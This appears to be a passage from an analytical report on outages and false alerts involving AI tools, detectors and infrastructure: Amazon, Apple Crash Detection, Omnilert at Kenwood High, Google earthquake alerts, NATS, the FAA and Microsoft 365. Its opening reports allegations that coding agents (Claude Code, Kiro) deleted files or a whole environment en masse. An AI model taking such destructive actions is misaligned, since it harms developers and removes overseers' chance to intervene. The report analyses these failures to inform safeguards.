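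A limit on the rate of change gives people time to intervene. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that another coding agent, Claude Code, deleted a developer's files at about 466 a second. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, it would have deleted about 17 in the same time. The limit has to count the items deleted rather than the commands, because a single command can delete a whole environment. It is hard to say whether a limit would have helped at AWS without knowing how many commands Kiro used. Releasing the change in stages would have added little, since it was already confined to one region.

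### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst, on 5 March, customers could not reach the checkout, their account details or product prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, the reference was removed before the meeting it was prepared for.

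Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

According to that explanation, the failure involved at least four steps: the old wiki page misled the AI tool, the tool misled the engineer, the engineer made a change, and the retail systems did not contain its effects. The tool contributed to the failure even though it wrote no code. Restricting its permissions would not have helped, because the engineer carried out the change. A second reviewer might have caught the mistake, but not by checking the same wiki. The earliest remedy would have been to correct or delete the page, or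 to have the tool show the page's age beside the advice.

The press and Amazon also disagree about what changed afterwards. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of retail infrastructure, wrote that best practices for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Tom's Hardware reports that he sent an email requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes before release. Amazon denies requiring any new approvals for engineers who use AI tools. Wharton's analysis nevertheless presents the extra reviews as fact.

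### Whether AI-assisted changes fail more often

Amazon said in February that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Treadwell's document suggests that they were more common, but a list of incidents cannot establish this without the number of changes that went well. An invented month of software changes shows what data a comparison would need.

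| | With AI help | Without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Changes that caused an outage | 20 | 10 |
| Failure rate | 0.33% | 0.25% |

AI-assisted changes cause 20 of the 30 outages here, but this is no evidence that they fail more often than other changes. They make up 60% of all changes, so even if AI made no difference, we would expect them to cause 18 of the outages, give or take about three by chance. A fair comparison would also have to match the changes by difficulty, since engineers may keep the hardest work for themselves or hand it to the agent.

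By the same reasoning, one AI-linked incident out of four in March is weak evidence about whether AI makes failures more likely. Amazon had reportedly set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so AI was probably involved in many changes, both good and bad. The count also depends on whether "AI-assisted" includes advice from AI or only AI-written code, since the wiki incident involved only advice. Even if AI doesn't change the failure rate, a company that uses agents to make twice as many changes will have twice as many outages unless its checks improve.

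Amazon's use of agents has kept growing. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes how thousands of autonomous agents wrote all the code for a program that imitates AWS on a developer's computer. In the same month, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had revised its guidelines for engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use. An agent's mistakes are much less dangerous in an emulator than in a live service, and engineers can use an emulator to rehearse a risky change. But if the emulator accepts a command that the real AWS would handle differently, a bad change can pass its test and fail in production.

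## False and missed alerts in emergency services

AWS carried out Kiro's deletion without a second person looking at it. In emergency services, a detector's alert usually goes to a person before anyone acts on it, such as a dispatcher who answers the call or a safety officer who looks at the picture. These people can stop a false alert if they have time to check it and their finding reaches everyone who might act on the alert. They can do much less about an emergency that the detector misses or underestimates. All of these problems occurred with Apple's Crash Detection, a gun detector in Baltimore County's schools and Google's earthquake warnings for Android phones.

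### Crash Detection on the ski slopes

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022. On an iPhone 14 or a recent Apple Watch, software combines motion sensor readings with other signals, such as sound and location, to estimate whether the owner has been in a severe car crash. Apple trained the detection algorithms on recordings of real driving and crashes, so the detector is an AI component.

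When the software detects a crash, the device sounds an alarm and displays a message. If the owner does not dismiss it within 20 seconds, the device sends an automated voice message to the nearest 911 centre, according to KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology*. The device has to call when no one responds, because the feature exists for people who are unconscious or trapped. But an unhurt skier with a helmet on and a phone in an inside pocket may not notice the alarm in time to stop the call.

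The Colorado Sun reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash notifications from the county's four ski areas over one weekend in December 2022. None involved an emergency. At least five Colorado counties with busy ski areas had record numbers of automated calls that season, according to GearJunkie. The sheriff of Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls from 1 December onward, according to FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. Roller coasters could also set off the detector, and University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022) mentions 12 calls in three weeks from riders of one in Ohio.

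A range or format check could not have caught these calls, because each was a normal emergency message with false content. The Colorado dispatchers called each owner back, and if nobody answered, a deputy asked ski patrollers to check the location. Trina Dummer, the centre's interim director, complained that this took essential resources away from people who needed them.

Dispatchers in another Summit County, in Utah, disagreed and asked skiers to leave the feature on, because someone could hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight. According to AppleInsider, however, they were getting three to five calls a day, while the Colorado centre averaged about 35 a day over its busy weekend. The Utah dispatchers could more easily follow up every call.

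Apple adjusted Crash Detection in late 2022 with the iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2 updates, and sent four employees to observe the Colorado dispatchers for a day. A spokesperson said the feature had already helped save several lives. In February 2023 it was still unclear whether the updates had reduced false calls from the slopes, partly because users take time to install them, according to iphonewalle's *Apple Responds to Yet Another Report About iPhone 14's Crash Detection Feature* (2023). Evidence from later winters is scarce, and a simple count of false calls would be hard to interpret because more skiers carry such phones every year. Even a steady count could mean that the detector had improved.

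### Why most calls can be false

In a hypothetical example, 100 severe crashes happen each day among people who carry a crash-detecting phone. The detector finds 90 of them and misses 10. It also makes 1,000 false calls. Dispatchers therefore receive 1,090 automated calls, of which about 8% are genuine.

The detector may still seem excellent to its owners. If 10 million people carry the phone, 1,000 false calls a day is an average of one per phone every 27 years. Few of the calls are genuine because the base rate, the proportion of real emergencies among all the events the detector examines, is low. Severe crashes are so rare that even a tiny error rate on ordinary days produces more false calls than there are crashes to report.

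The base rate also varies from place to place. A ski slope has many hard falls and no car crashes, so the same detector does much worse there than on a motorway. If 8% of the calls from Colorado's slopes had been genuine, the chance of finding no emergency among 71 calls would have been about 0.2%, so the real share was almost certainly lower.

Dispatchers would have heard about some of the 90 genuine crashes anyway. If a witness or the driver also calls 911 in four out of five of them, only 18 of the 1,090 automated calls, fewer than 2%, report a crash that dispatchers would otherwise have missed. Those 18 may matter most, since they include drivers who run off empty roads at night.

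### Choosing a threshold

A detector of this kind typically produces a score, and its engineers choose the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. The middle row of the table repeats the invented example, and the other two rows show what might happen at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Crashes detected | Crashes missed | False calls | Share of calls that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
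| Low | 98 | 2 | 3,000 | 3% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 200 | 26% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 20 more crashes and adds 800 false calls, or 40 for each extra crash. Lowering it again finds only eight more crashes, with 250 extra false calls for each. If a false call takes ten minutes to resolve, the first change adds nearly seven hours of work per extra crash found, and the second adds nearly 42.

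Seven hours of dispatchers' time is worth spending to save a life, but a small dispatch centre may not have that time to spare. Other callers then have to wait, as Waymo's stopped cars waited for remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout. Apple sets the threshold and the counties handle the false calls, so neither has a strong reason to weigh missed emergencies against false calls.

Changing the detection threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better detector or more information, such as the phone's location. The software could require stronger evidence of a crash when the phone appears to be on a ski run, though it might then miss a crash on a nearby road.

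Call-backs also help dispatchers tell real crashes from false alerts. Suppose that dispatchers call back all 1,090 numbers, and that 700 of the 1,000 people behind the false calls answer, as do 30 of the 90 crash victims. That leaves 360 unanswered call-backs, 60 of them to people in real crashes. A deputy who follows up one of these has a one-in-six chance of finding a real crash, compared with one in twelve without the call-backs. The benefit depends on people answering, and in Colorado they often did not, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, so many false calls still went to the deputies.

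### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells Gun Detect, software that searches video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert (2026) says it trained its AI on carefully selected real-world images. By spring 2024, Baltimore County, Maryland, had connected the system to more than 7,000 cameras in its schools.

Omnilert's monitoring staff first review an alert about a possible gun and forward it to the school system's safety officials if they cannot dismiss it. The officials then validate or cancel the alert, and only a validated alert should go to the police.

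Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system required calling the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts for the school system and fewer than four calls to the police. Matthews cautions that the alerts that didn't require police were not all software mistakes, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

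On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was holding a bag of Doritos while he waited outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. The inspector general concluded that the gun-detection software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand and to an object that extended slightly beyond his fingers. According to a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, the software gave a 90% probability that he had a gun. Few of the software's alerts needed the police, so if other alerts had similar scores, 90% cannot have meant that nine in ten showed a real gun.

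The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
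| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The lawsuit says at least six police cars came. Many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four friends kneel, put them in handcuffs and searched them, but found no gun. The safety officials had caught the detector's error 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The principal, Kate Smith, could reach the police without going through the safety officials. Under the school system's procedure, principals receive alerts only for awareness, but nothing in the system enforced that limit.

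Smith also told the inspector general that she had not noticed the cancellation, which the system had sent as a text message about ten minutes before she contacted the resource officer. She had opened the link in the original alert, paused the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text, The Baltimore Banner reports. Smith said she noticed the text only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds, but Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The disagreement matters for prevention because a clearer display would help users who miss the message, but not those who read it and call the police anyway.

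The cancellation apparently did not reach the officers on their way to the school. The system sent it automatically to the people who had received the original alert, according to the complaint as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Ten of those 15 recipients worked for the police department, so the department had the correct information. The resource officer, however, forwarded the police a screenshot from Smith, which no later message could update.

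The message also became more definite as it was passed on. Smith had written that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*. But the first officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who had been told of the doubt might have approached the students differently.

Omnilert had maintained that its system operated as designed. After the lawsuit, it apologised for what the students had gone through. It said that everyone who received the alert had been notified of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This may describe the software accurately, but notifying the original recipients was not enough once one of them had passed the alert on. The inspector general's finding about zooming also suggests that Omnilert could have made the cancellation harder to miss.

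The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, train staff twice a year, and use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The school system agreed and said it had retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Sending alerts to fewer people should help, because any recipient could pass on an outdated one. Training is a weaker safeguard because a principal has to remember a rarely used procedure while worrying about a possible gunman. The inspector general could not verify that earlier training had taken place because the school system provided no attendance records.

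Two technical changes could have worked even if the principal forgot the procedure. The link in the original message could open a page with the alert's current status printed across the picture, so Smith would have seen "cancelled". Police dispatchers could check an alert's status with the safety office before sending officers. This call-back would catch an old alert whoever had forwarded it. A principal who has seen a gun in person should still be able to call the police directly, without waiting for either check.

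The students are asking the court to bar the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. They are also seeking damages. The court has not yet ruled on their claims.

Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software does not use a person's race or gender. But image software can make more mistakes with some groups of people even when it receives no information about race, so comparing the rates of false alerts for different groups would be a better test. That comparison would not show whether the principal and the police would have responded the same way to white students, which the family and Engel doubt.

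Omnilert calls missing a real gun the worst possible outcome, and it faces a separate lawsuit over such a case. In January 2025 a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville. A student injured in the attack alleges that Omnilert's system was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting started. The complaint also says the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit the system. These claims are also unproven. A lower threshold might help the system detect a gun that appears small or blurred, but it would also cause more false alerts like the one at Kenwood, and it would not help when no camera can see the gun.

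### Underestimated earthquakes in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts detects earthquakes with phones' accelerometers, which measure movement and can register the first seismic waves when a phone is lying still. Google combines the signals from many phones to estimate where an earthquake began and how large it is, then warns people farther away before the more destructive waves reach them. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. According to Physics World, the system relies on the same principles of wave propagation as traditional warning systems. It is therefore closer to a rule-based detector than to an AI component, although its formulas may contain values fitted to past earthquakes.

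The system has two main warnings. "TakeAction" overrides a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, while the weaker "BeAware" goes to areas with a predicted shaking intensity of 3 or 4. To choose the warning for each area, the system estimates the earthquake's magnitude, or overall size, and uses it to predict the intensity of shaking there. If the magnitude estimate is too low, the predicted intensity is too low everywhere, and people who need the stronger warning get the weaker one or none.

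A small change in predicted intensity can affect a very large number of people. Suppose an earthquake shakes everyone within 150 kilometres hard enough to justify the stronger warning, but the system estimates this distance at five kilometres. The stronger warning then covers only 1/900 of the area it should.

On 6 February 2023, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck Turkey and Syria, and another of magnitude 7.7 struck about nine hours later. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. Google's Android early warning system detected both but underestimated their size. It sent only 469 TakeAction alerts for the first earthquake when it should have sent 10 million, according to techyes' *Google's Android early warning system severely underestimated Turkey's lethal earthquakes*.

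UNDEF's *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas* nevertheless describes the warnings as a small scientific victory that may have saved lives. It reports that more than half a million people received an alert about the first earthquake and four million about the second, a few seconds to a minute in advance. Both accounts can be true, because nearly everyone warned about the first earthquake got the weaker message, and millions who needed the stronger one apparently got no alert. The first earthquake also struck before dawn, when a message that did not override Do Not Disturb could easily fail to wake people.

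According to Science Media Centre Spain, early warning systems have to estimate an earthquake's size from only the beginning of the seismic record. A very large earthquake can keep growing for a minute or more, so its first seconds may resemble those of a smaller one. Waiting for more data would make the estimate more reliable, but people near the epicentre would lose the few seconds of warning they have. There is also no time for a person to confirm the alert, so the system requires matching signals from many phones, which prevents a single dropped phone from triggering a false alert. This requirement does not correct a magnitude formula that underestimates the largest earthquakes, because the same formula processes the signals from all the phones.

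A system can send an early warning and upgrade it when the estimate rises. The stronger message then has to reach people who have already read the weaker one and perhaps gone back to sleep. In Baltimore County, too, a second message had to change what the reader believed after the first.

Google also collected voluntary survey responses from more than 1.5 million people who had received alerts between February 2023 and April 2024. Physics World reports that 85% had felt shaking, and that 36% had received the alert before it started, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. The results are encouraging about false alerts, since most respondents had been in a real earthquake. But they provide little information about missed alerts, because the survey did not include people who felt an earthquake and received no warning.

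Stogaitis and colleagues later revised the algorithm and reran it on the first Turkish earthquake, for which it would have sent 10 million TakeAction alerts. This is good evidence that the phones had recorded enough to support a much stronger warning, and that the original algorithm was the weak point. It is weaker evidence of how the revised algorithm would perform in the next great earthquake, because the engineers already knew this one's size when they made the changes. A fairer test would use large earthquakes that played no part in the revision, and many smaller ones to check that the algorithm does not overestimate them. If it often woke millions of people for harmless tremors, some would turn the warnings off.

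## Air traffic and cloud shutdowns with no established AI fault

The algorithm that led Google's alert system to underestimate the Turkish earthquakes was closer to a fixed formula than to a learned model. Conventional software and equipment can also shut down infrastructure across a whole country. In August 2023, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of every flight plan for UK airspace. On 12 November 2026, a Microsoft failure cut people off from their email for almost a day. The next day, a faulty installation in Arkansas stopped nearly all departures in the United States. Nobody has shown that an AI component caused any of these shutdowns, though many people suspected AI in the November outages.

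### A valid flight plan with a duplicated name

NATS controls air traffic over the UK. The fullest account of its 2023 failure is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator. NATS also published its own investigation.

Before a flight, the airline files a plan that lists waypoints, the named points along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends the result to the countries that need it. At NATS's centre in Swanwick, a program called FPRSA-R works out which part of the route lies in UK airspace and passes that part on for controllers to use.

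On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, FPRSA-R received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that complied with international rules. The program found the waypoint where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the one where it would leave. It accepted a waypoint as the exit only if the airline's original plan also contained it. The first two candidates failed this test because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The program accepted the match, which produced a route on which the aircraft left UK airspace before entering it.

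The program recognized that this was impossible. It disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode to keep bad data away from the controllers.

More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, so a duplicate alone could not have caused the failure. NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold, including that the true exit point was missing from the airline's plan. FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering this combination. One failure in 15 million plans works out at one every five years at NATS's volume of traffic, and this one stopped the whole system.

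### Why the backup stopped too

The backup copy of FPRSA-R was in a separate room with its own power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It took over immediately, received the same flight plan, calculated the same impossible route and disconnected itself. All automatic processing stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. This was a common-cause failure because both copies had the same gap in their code.

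NATS and the software's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures. Identical copies protect well against these because two machines that fail at random rarely fail at the same time.

A backup with different software might have kept working. NATS has such backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said that developing and checking a second program for flight plans would cost too much. A cheaper safeguard would be to keep the backup from receiving any input that has just stopped the primary. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have included this safeguard.

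The panel thought that the system should at least have been able to quarantine a plan, setting it aside for a person to handle while processing the others. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that later messages amend earlier ones, so a lost plan could corrupt what follows. A limit that let the program set aside one bad plan and stop only if, say, five failed within a minute would largely answer the first objection. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because staff at Swanwick already corrected by hand the few plans that the software rejected.

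NATS weakened its own case in June 2024, when its tests found that the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R would have sent this plan to a person and kept processing the rest. That version had a check that recognized a nonsensical route. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known the check existed, so it could not have asked Frequentis Comsoft to keep it. The CAA had audited neither version because it judged the safety risk to be low.

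Both versions lacked a second safeguard, the logic for handling duplicate waypoints. NATS's design document described this logic, but Frequentis Comsoft acknowledged that it had missed it when writing the code. The formal tests used large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans, none of which had the combination that caused the failure. A test written directly from that passage of the design document would have been much more likely to find the gap.

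### Four hours of stored data

The shutdown did not affect flights at first, because the system that supplies controllers' screens always holds processed data for the next four hours, and controllers could keep working from it. But aircraft change their speed, height and route, so the stored data slowly became less accurate. Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with 800 an hour for the software on a busy day. They had to use most of that capacity to update plans for aircraft already in the air.

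| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:32 | Both copies of FPRSA-R stop |
| 8:59 | Engineers try to restart the software |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | A specialist engineer reaches Swanwick |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The stored data run out |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts Frequentis Comsoft |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
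| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last limits end |

Restarting FPRSA-R did not help because the message switch before it in the chain removed a plan from its queue only after FPRSA-R had finished processing it. The bad plan therefore stayed at the front of the queue and stopped FPRSA-R again at every reconnection. Engineers had paused new messages but did not know that the bad plan was waiting in a different queue, and the error log did not identify it. Both programs were working as their designers intended, and the fault was in how they interacted. Frequentis Comsoft, which knew both programs, estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being called.

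NATS argues that storing more than four hours of data would achieve little, because after about two hours there are too many changes for staff to enter by hand. That seems right for a long outage, but calling the supplier sooner looks more promising. Automatic processing resumed 108 minutes after NATS called the supplier, so a call at 9:00 might have restored it by 10:48, just before the first limits took effect. That estimate is optimistic, because the supplier said the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out other causes.

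The four-hour store and the limits on traffic protected people in the air, and NATS found no safety incidents that day. But the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS expected to pay a penalty of about £1.8 million, so it had limited financial incentive to prevent such disruption.

The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to keep more airspace open during a failure, match its engineers' shifts to demand, review how it checks suppliers' software, and explain which systems have backups that run different software. NATS estimated that keeping a specialist engineer on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel did not think this was justified all year, but saw a case for it in the busy summer months.

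By March 2026, 32 of the recommendations were complete or part of normal practice and two were waiting for more evidence from NATS, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026). The count is slightly generous because the "embedded" category covers actions planned into continuing work, whose results are still to come (CAA, 2025).

### The router in El Dorado, Arkansas

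The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a telecommunications network to carry radar and radio signals to its control centres. The contractor L3Harris has run this network since 2002 and is replacing its copper lines with optical fibre. The work at a radio transmitter site in El Dorado included a Juniper device that lets older and newer parts of the network communicate. Juniper is part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE).

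FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the account that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee on 1 December 2026. A technician tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly, and eventually forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

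The flood reached about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. Older equipment could not handle that many. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres for high-altitude traffic had intermittent radar and radio, sometimes on both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

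The FAA stopped nearly all departures for four to five hours, the longest ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. Travel Noire reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked and that about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Over three days, the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

A rate limit could have stopped most of the flood of connection attempts. If the older equipment had accepted at most ten attempts a second from any one site, it would have let through only 4% or 5% of the flood. El Dorado might still have lost its connection, but the other sites would have had a much better chance of keeping theirs. A format check would probably not have stopped the flood if the individual attempts were valid and only their number was abnormal.

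L3Harris had reason to think the installation was safe, because its technicians had fitted the same kind of device at least 68 times without problems, according to WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress*. But a long run of successes is weak evidence about a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. If one site in 100 had a line fault that could trigger a flood, technicians would have about an even chance of completing 68 installations without encountering one. FedScoop reports that more than 3,600 devices are planned, so at that rate about 36 sites would have such a fault. Containing floods is therefore a better safeguard than relying on perfect installations, although testing the fibre line after the failed attempt in October would have taken little effort.

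The FAA's backup lines had already failed twice in 2025. At Newark, the second line "did not kick in" when the first failed, according to an official's testimony quoted in CBN's *New Details About Newark Airport Snafus*. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that cuts in two cables in Dallas disabled both the primary and secondary paths, and that the FAA said L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked. In November 2026, the backup copper line helped spread the flood. A backup line protects the network only if it starts when needed, takes a separate route and can block a fault from the other side.

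The previous ground stop on this scale, in 2023, came after contract workers deleted critical files from the system that warns pilots of hazards, according to WUWM's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

### Who was responsible for the flood

On 30 November, L3Harris blamed the nationwide FAA outage on an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. It said it had asked the manufacturer, HPE, to modify its software, but HPE said it had received no such request. According to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, HPE's chief executive maintains that the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary feature switched on for multicasting (sending one message to many receivers).

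Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy sided largely with the manufacturers. "This was our vendor's [L3Harris's] error," he told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. A postmortem by Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, found that the two manufacturers' equipment can work together if engineers integrate it properly. It also found that L3Harris prolonged the trouble by detecting it late, The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports.

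These accounts disagree more about who was responsible than about what physically happened. Two devices can be compatible in one configuration and incompatible in another, so L3Harris's "incompatibility" and HPE's "worked as configured" may describe the same fault. L3Harris chose the configuration, but the FAA also takes part in testing new equipment, and Duffy admitted that the agency should have supervised its contractor better. Everyone involved has an interest in the answer, since the companies want to avoid blame and the government is asking Congress for another $50 billion to replace old equipment.

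The FAA's root-cause analysis is still preliminary. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and to audit the FAA's oversight. He told senators that L3Harris had not handed over the network logs from 13 November. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been reviewing the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if the officials could read the logs there but had not been given a copy. The FAA has suspended further installations and switched off the suspect function on more than 60 similar devices.

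### SMART, the planning tool that arrived three days earlier

On 10 November, three days before the ground stop, the FAA extended an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to all 22 regional centres. According to Boston 25 News, the $875 million system combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to show where congestion may develop. A team near Washington studies the results and sends its analysis to the FAA's command centre. The command centre then makes recommendations to controllers across the country, and people decide how to act on them.

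The timing made SMART an obvious suspect. The FAA and the tool's developer, Air Space Intelligence, both denied that it was the cause, but both would be embarrassed if it were. The dispute over the router provides better evidence, because L3Harris has a strong interest in finding another culprit and its investigation still traced the flood to network equipment. HPE and Cisco, which also have reasons to deflect blame, point to the same installation. The trouble at El Dorado began on 21 October, almost three weeks before SMART's national launch.

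SMART's advisory role is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the tool could not have stopped departures by itself. Any program that exchanges data over a network can add to that network's load, though there is no public evidence that SMART did so.

House Democrats had raised different concerns a month before the ground stop. In a letter of 13 October, they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine SMART. They wrote that air traffic staff apparently had little say in its development and had received limited training. They also feared it might interfere with controllers' judgement or invent safety-critical information.

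The router findings do not resolve these concerns. If SMART underestimated a storm, the same faulty recommendation could reach many centres, and each controller would see only part of the situation. Human approval would help if staff had their own weather and traffic data and the training to recognize a bad recommendation. An audit could test this by comparing SMART's past forecasts with what happened and recording how often specialists overruled it.

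### How Microsoft's failover spread the fault

Microsoft 365 reaches its users through gateways, groups of servers that direct traffic to services such as email. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that Microsoft attributed the 12 November outage to three causes. The first was a defect in a software fix that Microsoft had released gradually from July. Under some heavy loads, the defect made parts of the software wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

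The second cause was a failover, a switch to a backup when something fails. About 15 hours before the outage, it had moved the Teams chat and meeting service from another gateway to the one that also carried email. The third cause was an unrelated problem that had put nearly 14% of this gateway's capacity out of service. Microsoft says the missing capacity would have done no harm on its own.

A hypothetical gateway shows how these causes combine. It has 100 servers, and a hidden defect freezes any server that receives more than 90 requests a second.

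| Situation | Working servers | Requests a second | Requests per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 7,000 | 70 |
| Extra Teams traffic only | 100 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Missing servers only | 86 | 7,000 | 81 |
| Both | 86 | 8,000 | 93 |
| After 26 more servers freeze | 60 | 8,000 | 133 |
| After 66 more servers freeze | 20 | 8,000 | 400 |

Neither problem alone pushes a server past 90, but both together do. Traffic software then sends the frozen servers' requests to the remaining ones, which makes them freeze sooner. Redirecting requests is normally the right response to a broken server, but it is harmful when load is causing the servers to break. At Microsoft, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding within two hours.

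In the example, refusing 260 of the 8,000 requests at the start would have kept all 86 servers below the limit, so about 3% of requests would have failed instead of nearly all. The engineers would not have needed to know about the defect, because a server can start refusing requests whenever its responses slow down. Refusing requests also helps with recovery. Microsoft's restarted servers froze again under the waiting traffic until engineers repaired them in groups and restored the traffic gradually, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

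Unlike NATS, Microsoft has two independent gateway systems of different designs, so a defect in one would not normally appear in the other. However, the failover put both systems' traffic on the one with the defect. Different software therefore protects a service only if the remaining system can carry the extra load. Microsoft also partitions its network to contain failures, but a separate problem made this ineffective.

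Staged release, which Cloudflare's repairs also depend on, did not reveal the defect because the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. By November, the change was too old for Microsoft's normal tools to reverse quickly, so engineers had to prepare a new update.

The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. Most affected users could not open their mailboxes, and many emails arrived late. In Britain, some police forces had trouble with email and online crime reporting. The National Police Chiefs' Council told people with urgent concerns to phone, and to call 999 in an emergency. This fallback was simple and effective because 999 did not depend on Microsoft's email, though anyone who could report a crime only in writing would have had to wait.

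IBTimes UK mentions no effects on hospitals, though a hospital that used the service could have lost referrals or test results sent by email.

### Did AI-discovered weaknesses cause the outages?

Within days, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. A popular explanation was that AI tools were finding security weaknesses faster than before, so organisations were hurrying to install patches, and the patches broke old systems. On this theory, the hurried patching would cause the harm even if the AI tools worked perfectly.

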